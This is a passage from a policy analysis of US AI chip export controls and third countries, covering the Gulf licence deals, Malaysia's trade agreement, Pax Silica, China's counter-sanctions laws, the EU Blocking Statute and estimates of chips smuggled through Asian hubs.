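Chipmaking equipment from Japan and the Netherlands competes with American equipment or, in ASML's case, has no American equivalent. If the United States had only stopped its own firms from selling to China, Tokyo Electron could have taken some of their orders, which trade lawyers call backfilling. A hub that resells Nvidia chips cannot backfill, because it makes no chips of its own. Washington needs information and police work from it instead.

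American law also reached the chips more easily than the machines. The foreign direct product rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip, but a Dutch machine with less than 25% American content could often fall outside US jurisdiction unless BIS wrote a special rule and risked a quarrel with an ally. A Dutch licence requirement covered these machines without the need for such a rule.

The same law would also achieve less in Malaysia than in the Netherlands, because AI servers are harder to track than chipmaking machines. ASML sells well under 200 immersion machines a year. Each is the size of a bus, takes months to install and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running, so one licensing office near the factory can monitor nearly the whole trade. AI servers, by contrast, fit on a pallet and can be handled by thousands of resellers.

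Cooperation restricted the equipment states' sales to a major customer. China bought nearly half of the systems ASML sold in some quarters of 2024, many of them older models that the rules still allowed. American officials later pressed for further limits, on servicing machines that Chinese factories already owned. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in 2026 during a dispute over ASML's exports, according to *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*, from the Dutch technology site IO+.

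### Chips with conditions in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia do not make leading chips or the machines that produce them, but they have money and cheap energy and want to build some of the world's largest data centres. Since 2023 they have needed American licences for the chips, which lets Washington attach conditions to the sale.

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced an AI campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42, an Emirati technology group, would build it. The public terms were:

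- **Location and operators.** The campus would be in Abu Dhabi, and American companies would run the data centres and sell cloud services from them.
- **Access.** The computing power would be reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, who would have to check the identity of their customers.
- **Diversion.** The Emirates would align its national security rules with American ones, including protections against chips leaking elsewhere.
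- **Investment.** The Emirates would also pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

The governments did not publish the details that would matter most to an inspector, such as who counts the chips, how often, and whether an approved provider may serve a Chinese company's Dubai office. Some of this presumably appears in the export licences, which BIS keeps confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how strict the audits are.

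G42 had already made a similar bargain. It removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft put US$1.5 billion into the company in April 2024, with an assurance agreement that both governments backed. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, has also promised not to buy from Huawei.

Chip deliveries lagged behind the announcements. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal could let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In November, Microsoft said it had installed the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration, and that new licences allowed it to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. Later that month, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to "rigorous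 security and reporting requirements".

Only the first Microsoft figure counts chips that had arrived; the others are permissions. If each of the 35,000 chips scores at least as high as a B200, together they provide at least 1.26 billion units of total processing performance (35,000 × 36,000). That is 105 times the amount that BIS now calls "significant" when a data centre rents it to Chinese customers. But 35,000 chips is only about a third of the 100,000 a year that the preliminary deal would have given G42.

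These licence conditions are easier to enforce than most treaties. A licence holder that breaks them can be punished under US law, and BIS can refuse to license more chips. Enforcement doesn't require the Emirates to pass a law or a court to decide what "align" means. But Washington's leverage depends on the customer wanting more chips, so it would weaken if Chinese chips became good enough or if a buyer decided it didn't need more.

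### Malaysia's promise to "align"

Some of the strongest written commitments are in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Trump and Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Under Article 5.2, Malaysia "shall, through its domestic regulatory process, cooperate with the United States" on sensitive technology, "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and stop its companies from backfilling (American Presidency Project, *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade*, 2025).

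Malaysia's obligation depends largely on how the sentence is parsed. If "shall" governs "align" directly, Malaysia has to bring its rules into line with every American export control. If "align" only describes what the two countries will cooperate to do, Malaysia has to cooperate, but how far it goes is open to discussion.

Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, reads the article mildly. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says that the article "merely" commits the two countries to cooperate in controlling sensitive goods, and that any implementation remains subject to Malaysian law. Washington's own summary, USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, also refers to "cooperating on export controls". But the ministry's answer omits "align", the word that had worried people. The reference to Malaysia's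 regulatory process more naturally describes how Malaysia would carry out the duty, and does not remove it.

The phrase "in force" is also ambiguous. It could mean the controls that existed on the day of signature or whatever controls exist at any given time. Under the second reading, Malaysia would have had to match the November 2026 restrictions on renting computing power to Chinese companies, although its own permit applies only to chips that leave the country or pass through it.

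A separate, softer paragraph covers the Entity List and American sanctions lists. Under it, Malaysia is to cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' transactions with listed parties, consistent with domestic law. The advice to data centres about Megaspeed closely fits this kind of cooperation.

In exchange, the United States promised very little on chips. If it decides that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its export controls, but it does not have to. Under Article 7.4, the agreement does not prevent either side from imposing extra tariffs to protect its security, and a party that thinks the other has broken the agreement has to consult first only "when practicable".

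The ministry explained that Malaysia signed the agreement because, without it, Malaysian goods would face an American tariff of 24% or higher instead of 19%, and some would lose exemptions. Malaysia exported RM198.65 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, including RM56.2 billion of semiconductors. The export control clause was one of the concessions Malaysia made for access to that market, so it is weak evidence of how much Malaysia agrees with American chip policy.

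### A signed agreement that is not in force

The agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, or on another date they agree on. MITI confirmed this in February, according to Bernama's *ART Will Only Come Into Force After Malaysia, US Exchange Notices* (2026). The Star's *ART trade deal still under review* (2026) reported that by then the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wanted to "redefine certain matters, including sovereignty and national interest" before ratifying.

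On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce. WTO Center's *Malaysia is the first country to cancel the US tariff agreement*, a second-hand account on a Vietnamese trade site, reports that Johari said after the ruling that the agreement was no longer in force, and concludes that Malaysia had withdrawn. That conclusion looks wrong, because the agreement had never taken effect and Malaysia was still considering whether to ratify it months later. The pact remained unratified in June, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). In July Johari promised to consult MPs before deciding, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

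Malaysia has kept using the parts of its trade deal with the United States that it likes. Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026) reports that on 26 November Johari was still citing the agreed 19% tariff as a ceiling. Washington had offered a range of 18% to 25% under a different trade law, and the talks would run into the first quarter of 2027. The United States has used the new tariffs to press Malaysia to keep other promises in the deal. Yusof's *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (2026) reports that Malaysia's 10% rate in July, which was lower than its neighbours', depended on promised reforms against forced labour.

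As of early December 2026, Malaysia has no treaty duty to align with American export controls. By signing the agreement, it may have accepted a weaker obligation under the law of treaties not to defeat the agreement's purpose while ratification is pending, but it would be hard to argue that this obligation requires chip controls.

Anwar's latest description of the agreement is also narrower than its text. On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies be exported only to the United States, but nothing "beyond this threshold", as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. Article 5.2 does not contain that condition. It refers to all American export controls, and to Malaysian companies as well as American ones. If Malaysia is to ratify Anwar's version, Article 5.2 will have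 to be rewritten.

Cambodia signed the same type of agreement on the same day, with a comparable article on export controls. Indonesia and Thailand promised more general cooperation on export controls in joint statements with Washington in 2025. Beijing has objected to clauses of this kind.

### Intentions in Brussels and Pax Silica

The EU's commitments were more tentative. In the European Commission's *Joint statement United States-European Union framework agreement* (2025), published that August, the EU "intends to purchase" at least US$40 billion of American AI chips and "plans to work with the United States" to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, so that technology does not leak to "destinations of concern". Once the EU has adopted them, Washington "will endeavour to facilitate" the chip exports.

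Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025) took this to suggest that Washington would hold back the chips until Europe tightened its safeguards. The last sentence does read that way, but its offer to ease the chip trade had little force because the United States was hardly restricting that trade when the two sides wrote it. BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule three months earlier, and an ordinary buyer in almost any EU country could import Nvidia chips without a licence.

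The statement does not oblige the EU to do anything either, as the framework is not legally binding, according to the *Trade Explainer* (2025) from the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a think tank. The Commission also has only partial control over what it planned to work on, because EU law sets the common control list but national authorities issue most of the licences.

Pax Silica has more members and even looser wording. Singapore and six other countries signed the declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington technology think tank ITIF. The European Commission signed for the EU in June, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement without becoming a signatory, according to Startmag's *All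 about Pax Silica*.

Two versions of the Pax Silica text are in circulation. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, published at the launch, quotes a version in which the signatories understand the importance of "coordinating the enforcement" of their policies to protect sensitive technology. The copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers to "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" and replaces "coercive dependencies" with "excessive dependencies". The Lithuanian government's copy also has the milder wording, so that is probably the agreed text. It lets each government keep its own policies, whereas coordinating enforcement would require governments to plan it together. Singapore can therefore continue not to enforce unilateral controls.

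The signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack", from chips to AI models. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the declaration "non-binding" two days after the summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that the declaration came with no licensing requirements "yet".

| Text | What the partner says on controls | What Washington offers | Status in early December 2026 |
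|---|---|---|---|
| US–Malaysia agreement, October 2025 | "Shall" cooperate and align | "May" take cooperation into account | Signed but not in force |
| EU–US joint statement, August 2025 | "Plans to work" on similar requirements | "Will endeavour to facilitate" chip exports | Political statement, not binding |
| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | "Understands the importance" of cooperation on enforcement | "Will endeavor" to give trusted partners access | Active, not binding |

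### What alignment has bought

Countries that match US controls in their own law have gained at least one clear benefit. When BIS extended its reach over foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, on the grounds that they had comparable controls or were expected to adopt them. The exemption meant that ASML and Tokyo Electron dealt mainly with their own governments. Equipment from Singapore, Malaysia, South Korea and Taiwan was not exempted.

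The evidence on AI chips is less clear. The Diffusion Rule would have given 18 favoured partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, almost unrestricted access, while limiting Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states. But most of the 18 were old American allies, and several had taken no special steps on chips, so alliance explains the list at least as well as export controls do. Washington also dropped the rule before most of it applied.

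The Gulf states got large licences for chips they could not otherwise have bought, but they were not exempt from the licence requirement. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS restored that requirement in November 2026. The Emirates had signed Pax Silica by then.

New US rules on AI chip exports covered Singapore and Malaysia despite their commitments to Washington. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, yet eleven months later its officials were "studying the details" of a rule that named their country (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Malaysia had signed a promise to align and was operating a chip permit with American thresholds, and Indonesia and Thailand had promised to cooperate. All four received the same treatment as Brazil, which had made no comparable promise.

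A defender of the exchange could argue that Washington rewards governments for what they do rather than what they sign. Malaysia had not ratified its agreement, Singapore had never committed to enforcing American rules, and neither restricted remote access. The argument is reasonable for Singapore but only partly convincing for Malaysia, because its permit was a concrete action and BIS published no reason for discounting it.

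The division of responsibilities among US agencies may matter as much. The State Department runs Pax Silica, and the US Trade Representative negotiates tariffs. The Commerce Department licenses chips, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule. A foreign government can therefore earn goodwill with one agency and still face a licence requirement from another. Malaysia's agreement would not have prevented this even if it had been in force, because the wording "may take into account" does not bind Commerce.

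American ownership did spare buyers in the five countries, regardless of what the host government had signed. The Emirati deal likewise gave most of the campus to American operators. Washington evidently trusts a company it can punish at home more than a foreign government's promise. A country like Malaysia is therefore more likely to get chips by inviting American operators than by signing an export control clause, although its own data-centre companies would lose business.

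## Refusal to assist, and laws that penalise compliance

Governments that align their export controls with those of the US usually share some of its fears about Chinese AI. Others object to the US rules on principle, and most of these do no more than refuse to help. China, the target of the controls, has also passed laws that can penalise companies, including those in Malaysia and Singapore, for complying with the US rules.

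### The case against helping

The legal objection is that the United States has no authority over trade between foreigners. China's commerce ministry has made this objection in general terms, saying that it opposes unilateral sanctions that have neither UN approval nor a basis in international law, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions*. If a powerful state can decide alone what a Malaysian may sell to a Chinese company, small states lose the protection of rules they helped write.

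The claim that the controls are illegal under international law goes too far. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered a US trade embargo on Nicaragua and did not find that it breached the customary rule against intervention. The UN General Assembly regularly condemns unilateral economic coercion, but its resolutions are not binding. However, a government that only wants to withhold help doesn't need to show that the controls are illegal, because it never agreed to enforce them.

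A second objection is that enforcement means taking sides. In an interview in November 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that his country leaned towards neither China nor the United States, though he generally found Beijing easier to deal with (The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026)). A customs officer who holds a shipment because the buyer has a Chinese parent is carrying out one rival's policy against the other. But letting the shipment go also affects the rivalry, because any policy a government chooses affects who gets the chips. The government can still be neutral in the sense of applying the same test to everyone.

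In May 2025 China's commerce ministry also said that American guidance against Huawei's chips deprived other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and high-tech industries, as reported in Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025). Anwar raised a more practical concern about development on 6 December 2026, when he said that the new US restrictions could affect tens of thousands of Malaysian workers. He sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the impact (The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026)).

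This is a good argument against making every Malaysian data centre wait for an American licence, but not for tolerating diversion, because a server moved from Johor to Shenzhen does not help Malaysian industry.

China is also poorly placed to defend the principle, because it now makes similar claims itself. According to CTILS's law-firm note *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime* (2026), Chinese announcements since early 2026 increasingly forbid anyone, anywhere, to pass on sensitive Chinese goods to companies on Beijing's lists. A third country that accepted the principle would have to refuse to help enforce those rules too.

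Anwar's own position is less principled and probably easier to defend. He told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia could accept conditions on American chipmakers, comparing them to a Saudi oil investor's requirement that the oil go to Saudi Arabia for processing. If China imposed the same conditions, he said, "that is up to the companies" (The Straits Times). The comparison treats a US export control as an investor's condition, which Malaysia can tolerate without accepting American jurisdiction. But it does not fit the November rule, which also applies to Malaysian-owned companies that have no American investor.

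He now wants ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, to adopt a common position that would give Malaysia more leverage in ongoing talks. Agreement may be hard to reach. Four of the five countries on the BIS list are ASEAN members, but so is the Philippines, a US treaty ally that is not on the list.

### Hong Kong

Hong Kong has one of the clearest policies of non-implementation. In October 2022, American officials criticised the city after a yacht linked to a sanctioned Russian businessman moored there. In *Government spokesman responds to media enquiries*, the Hong Kong government said that it fully enforces UN sanctions, but does not implement other jurisdictions' unilateral sanctions and has no legal authority to act on them.

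Hong Kong's United Nations Sanctions Ordinance lets the chief executive make regulations to carry out Security Council sanctions, on instructions from China's foreign ministry. Hong Kong has no equivalent law for American sanctions lists, so an officer would have had no legal power to seize the yacht for Washington.

The Hong Kong government's tone has since hardened. In 2022 it noted that some countries impose sanctions "on the basis of their own considerations". In November 2024, in rejecting a letter from members of the US Congress to the Treasury secretary, it called such sanctions a "flagrant violation of the international order" (*Govt rejects US slander*, 2024).

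Hong Kong also runs its own licensing system for strategic goods, which covers imports as well as exports. Hong Kong Customs examines cargo, checks licences and prosecutes violations. On paper this is stricter than Malaysia's system, which has no import licence for AI chips. But its stated purpose is to keep the city from becoming a conduit for weapons of mass destruction while letting technology flow freely to legitimate commercial users. Those users would presumably include a Shenzhen company that wants servers to train a chatbot.

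When Hong Kong declines to help enforce US chip controls, it does so as part of their target, China, rather than as a third country. The United States treated the city separately from China in export control law until 2020, when Beijing imposed a national security law on it and President Trump ordered an end to the special treatment. BIS removed Hong Kong as a separate destination that December, so sending an H100 there now counts as sending it to China, and a company headquartered there counts as Chinese.

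Hong Kong is still a useful comparison for Singapore. Both are common-law ports that enforce UN sanctions and license strategic goods, and neither enforces unilateral controls. But Singapore tells companies to take foreign controls into account and prosecutes those who lie to get around them. Singapore also has more to lose, because Washington already treats Hong Kong like China for chips and can no longer threaten Hong Kong with that.

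### China's laws against compliance

China has built up several overlapping powers to retaliate against companies that carry out foreign restrictions:

| Instrument | What it allows | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Rules, January 2021 | The commerce ministry can forbid compliance with a named foreign measure | One order, in May 2026, over US sanctions on five refineries |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, June 2021 | Asset freezes, trade bans and visa bans against people involved in discriminatory measures | Several uses, including against seven American companies in August 2026 |
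| Decree 834, March 2026 | Investigations and countermeasures against foreigners who disrupt supplies to Chinese companies | No reported use over chips |
| Decree 835, April 2026 | A ban on carrying out measures that Beijing finds improper, and a "malicious entity list" | A finding in May 2026 against EU measures on foreign subsidies |

The Blocking Rules deal with foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with third countries. Under the procedure Geopolitechs describes, an affected Chinese company reports the problem to the ministry within 30 days, and officials from several departments assess whether the foreign measure is unjustified. If they decide it is, the ministry can order people not to recognise, enforce or observe it. A Chinese party that cannot obey the order without serious trouble abroad may ask for an exemption, and one that loses money because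 somebody else obeyed the foreign measure can sue for compensation in a Chinese court.

China did not use the rules for more than five years. Its first order under them concerned US sanctions over Iranian oil, and the Chinese law firm Fangda described the order as relatively narrow.

Decree 835 is broader. Once the State Council's legal department announces that a foreign measure is an improper use of extraterritorial jurisdiction, no organisation or individual may carry out the measure or help others do so. The penalties for foreigners on the malicious entity list include frozen assets, fines, and bans on trade, investment or receiving data from China. Reed Smith notes that the penalties can also extend to companies that a listed party controls. The Ministry of Justice made its first finding on 15 May 2026, according to CTILS's *China Continues to Develop its Anti-sanctions Toolkit and Put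 Them into Action*.

Decree 834 could matter just as much for chips. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) explains that the decree exposes foreign companies to countermeasures if they disrupt supply to Chinese companies. This might include a data centre operator that evicts a Chinese tenant, even if nobody has formally condemned the US rule behind the eviction.

China has punished companies for assisting with US measures. On 5 August 2026 it imposed countermeasures on an American testing company for helping the US telecoms regulator act against Chinese firms. On the same day it listed six other American companies, including Applied DNA Sciences, for assisting US measures against forced labour in Xinjiang. China does not appear to have used any of these powers against a third-country company for obeying the chip controls.

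### Warnings over chips

The clearest threat to such companies came on 13 May 2025, when BIS declared that using certain of Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls, reasoning that Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. BIS soon removed the phrase "anywhere in the world" from its press release but kept the underlying guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). Washington was now warning third countries against using Chinese chips, in addition to its usual demand that they keep American chips away from China.

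On 21 May the Chinese commerce ministry replied that "any organization or individual" implementing or helping to enforce the restrictions risked violating Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Wang (2025), in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). A Malaysian company choosing between Nvidia and Huawei could therefore offend the US by buying Huawei's chips, or China by citing American law as its reason for not buying them. Malaysia's government faced similar pressure that week. A deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the government distanced itself from the announcement a day later.

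China has put pressure on governments as well. In April 2025 it warned that it would retaliate against countries that made trade deals with Washington at China's expense. That November it expressed "grave concerns" to Malaysia about a US trade agreement in which Malaysia promised to align with US export controls.

China's response to the November 2026 rule was angry but more narrowly aimed. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures should the US side "insist on going its own way", but also asked for a return to consultation (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). That was tougher than its reply to BIS's guidance in June, when it only urged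 Washington to correct "its erroneous practices".

Neither November statement repeated the 2025 warning to companies that comply. This may be because Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping. Beijing also has reason to avoid punishing Southeast Asian data centres, since Chinese companies rent chips there. No countermeasure against the rule had been reported by 6 December.

### A data centre with a Chinese tenant

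A Malaysian-owned operator in Johor might rent 2,000 H100s to the local subsidiary of a Chinese internet company for training language models. The chips' combined processing performance would be 2,000 × 15,832, or about 31.7 million, which is above the US threshold of 12 million. The operator would have until 17 February 2027 to get a US licence for this tenant.

Applying for a licence is the obvious first step, but BIS will want to know who owns the tenant and what it does with the chips, and the tenant may be unable to answer freely. China's regulation on outbound investment, in force since July 2026, requires Chinese investors to follow secrecy and data-security rules before they give evidence to foreign law-enforcement bodies. It is unclear whether information for a licence application counts as evidence, but a cautious head office in Beijing might assume that it does.

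If BIS refuses, the operator could cut the tenant to 757 chips or end the lease. Either step would satisfy the US but may breach the contract. Courts in Malaysia and Singapore draw on English contract law, which usually excuses a party from performing because of foreign illegality only if the foreign law governs the contract or applies where the work has to be done. The servers are in Johor, so American law probably does neither. The Malaysian trade minister's statement that data centres should comply with the US rule helps politically but does not change the lease, so the operator needs a clause that lets it stop service when export controls require it.

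The tenant could also sue in China. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law allows claims against those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures, and Decree 835 would provide another way to sue if Beijing formally condemned the American rule. The risk to the operator depends on what it has in China. A company whose only assets are in Johor risks losing Chinese customers and suppliers, perhaps including the makers of its transformers or cooling equipment. A Singapore cloud company with a Shanghai office faces the same risks, and China can also freeze its bank accounts there and question its staff.

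The exemption procedure is little help to such a company. The ban in Decree 835 applies to any organisation, but only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for permission to carry out a condemned measure, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*. The Singapore parent therefore apparently could not apply, although its Shanghai subsidiary could.

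Keeping the tenant without a licence would put the operator's next order of Nvidia chips at risk, which is the larger danger for most data centres. Many operators will probably try to avoid an open choice by letting Chinese leases expire and citing commercial reasons, which would make it hard to prove that they were obeying American law. European courts have already faced this problem.

### The EU Blocking Statute

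The European Union adopted its Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996, after Congress passed laws that penalised foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. An annex lists the American laws to which it applies. For those laws, the statute:

- forbids EU companies to comply, whether by acting or by deliberately failing to act;
- bars EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them;
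- lets companies recover damages from whoever caused them loss by applying them;
- requires companies to tell the European Commission within 30 days if the laws affect their interests.

A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's. Member states set the penalties, which in Germany go up to €500,000.

The EU's blocking statute does not cover US chip controls because its annex lists only measures on Cuba and Iran. The Commission updated the annex in August 2018, after Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, and could propose adding the US export control rules to it. The Commission has shown no wish to do so, and in 2025 it said it planned to work towards security requirements like those of the United States.

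The leading case on the EU's blocking statute involved Telekom Deutschland, which supplied telephone and internet lines to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. The United States reimposed sanctions on the bank in November 2018, and within days Telekom cancelled its contracts. Telekom's parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued, and a Hamburg court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the statute required.

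The court answered in December 2021. It held that:

- The ban applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything.
- A company may normally end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a listed American law, the company has to prove that it had another reason.
- A national court can annul a termination that breaks the statute, unless this would have disproportionate effects on the company. The court has to weigh the likely economic losses, and can take into account whether the company asked the Commission for permission to comply.

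The second point makes the statute much easier to use, because the customer rarely has access to the supplier's internal emails. The third point partly offsets this, because the companies with the most to lose in America are the most likely to obey American law and also have the best case for being allowed to do so.

By then most large European companies had already left Iran. Total gave up a gas project, and Maersk and Siemens wound down their business there. EU exports to Iran fell from about €11 billion in 2017 to about €4.5 billion in 2019. The statute could not make a company start or renew a deal, and a fine of €500,000 was trivial compared with losing the American market.

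The EU's blocking statute has worked better in small cases and in negotiations. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about a hundred Cubans because an American investor was buying it. Austria opened proceedings under the statute, and the bank reopened the accounts after Washington exempted it. In the 1990s the statute and a complaint at the World Trade Organization helped the EU persuade the Clinton administration to keep suspending the part of the Cuba law that allowed lawsuits against European investors.

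### Whether a blocking law could work for chips

The closest precedent for chips is the Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982, when Britain and France issued orders blocking an American export control. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act to order several companies not to comply. France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver compressors. Washington retaliated by cutting the subsidiary off from American goods and technology, but it soon lifted the export control.

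But the European governments had advantages that Malaysia and Singapore lack. They were among America's most important allies, they acted together, their industries could make much of the equipment, and some of the American parts were already in Europe. A Malaysian order that forbade data centres to evict Chinese tenants might protect the chips already in their racks, but it could not make Nvidia ship more. It would also turn an operator's private decision to keep a tenant into national policy, and BIS could then cite Malaysia as a country that tolerates evasion.

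No third country appears to have proposed a blocking law against the US chip controls. Malaysia is considering a law that would make data centres disclose more about their chips, but Anwar's remark that such conditions are up to the companies suggests it is unlikely to forbid compliance. Governments might reconsider blocking laws if Huawei's chips became a good enough substitute for Nvidia's, since operators that no longer needed American supplies could risk losing them by obeying such a law.

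## How many restricted chips pass through the hubs

The harm a third country does to the chip controls by refusing to help Washington depends on how many chips leak through its territory. Nobody has a reliable count. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue, the number American politicians quote most often, is close to useless as a measure of smuggling because it is based on where Nvidia's customers received their invoices.

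### Singapore's 22%

In the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia attributed US$10.2 billion of revenue to Singapore, which was 22% of its total and 81% more than a year earlier, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*. Nvidia sorted these sales by billing location. It explained in its filing, which Wccftech quotes, that customers had their invoices sent to a central office in Singapore but the goods nearly always went elsewhere. The Singapore figure also included graphics cards for games, not just AI chips. Companies in Singapore use only about 1% of Nvidia's chips, according to 2025 statistics that Tham cites.

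Most of the chips billed through Singapore probably went to American data centres, so the gap between 22% and 1% should not be read as diversion. Technology companies put purchasing offices in Singapore partly for its tax treaties. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The gap is therefore weak evidence for the guess in Voronoi's *Nvidia Sales Revenue by Geographic Distribution (2010–2024)*, based on Singapore's role as an intermediary, that over a third of Nvidia's revenue depends on China.

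One quarter later, Nvidia began sorting revenue by the location of each customer's headquarters, and Singapore vanished from the table. Two invented sales show how much the choice matters:

| Measure | US cloud company buys through its Singapore office for a site in Texas | Singapore company buys for a data centre in Johor |
|---|---|---|
| Billing location (Nvidia's table until July 2025) | Singapore | Singapore |
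| Customer's headquarters (Nvidia's table since then) | United States | Singapore, now inside "Other" |
| Shipping destination | United States | Malaysia |

The new table is better for the first sale and no help with the second, which is the kind that worries Washington.

Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive three weeks earlier, defended the change at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. He said that shareholders would find it more helpful to know where Nvidia shipped its chips, according to IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026). But the new table does not show where the chips were shipped. In the *Segment Information* of its latest annual filing, Nvidia warns that the shipping location "may be different from our customers' headquarters location". John Reed Stark, a former lawyer at the US securities regulator,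 made the same criticism after the hearing, according to EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026). When a senator put the 22% to Huang, he replied, "It has never been 22 percent." Nvidia had reported that figure, although Huang was probably right about where the chips went.

Senator Dave McCormick gave a better reason for suspicion when he pointed out that Nvidia's Singapore revenue had grown from US$2 billion to US$23 billion in two years, about twice as fast as the company as a whole. More firms may have moved their purchasing to Singapore, but growth that large could also hide a diverter's orders. An even larger figure has circulated since November. Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's Singapore business had US$104 billion of external revenue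 in 2025. This presumably counts all sales that Nvidia's Singapore companies booked, wherever the buyer was, so it is an even worse measure of how many chips are in Singapore.

### What the 1% leaves out

Singapore's defenders can misuse the 1% figure just as easily. It counts chips in use, so it misses servers that only pass through a Singapore warehouse. A small share of Nvidia's sales can also be a large sum. Voronoi relays Nvidia's statement that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue in the year to January 2025. Revenue was US$130 billion, so the shipments could have been worth up to US$2.6 billion. That upper limit is more than six times the value of the transactions in the Aperia fraud case.

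A company in Singapore can also sell chips that never enter the country, but its invoices, emails and bank transfers are still there. The 22% therefore gives a fair idea of how much evidence Singapore's police could reach, though it doesn't show how much of the trade is illegal.

The same chip can also count towards several hubs' shares of the trade. A Singapore firm may buy it, a factory in Johor may build it into a server, and a company in Bangkok may take delivery. Adding up the hubs' shares would then count that chip three times.

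### Estimates of smuggled chips

The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in June 2025. The paper estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

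They extrapolated from known cases in the Chinese market, where reporters had found dozens of sellers of banned chips and learned roughly how many chips some of them sold. The researchers multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's yearly sales. A later study, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), reused this method and gives its inputs as 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips each. The geometric means of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, give a total of just under 120,000 chips. The lowest inputs give fewer than 8,000 chips and the highest give 1.8 million.

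The method provides good evidence that a substantial trade existed. It cannot show which countries the chips came through, because it starts from shops in China.

Epoch AI published its own estimate in April 2026. It measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's 8-bit speed counts as two. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. In physical chips, the estimates compare as follows:

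| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
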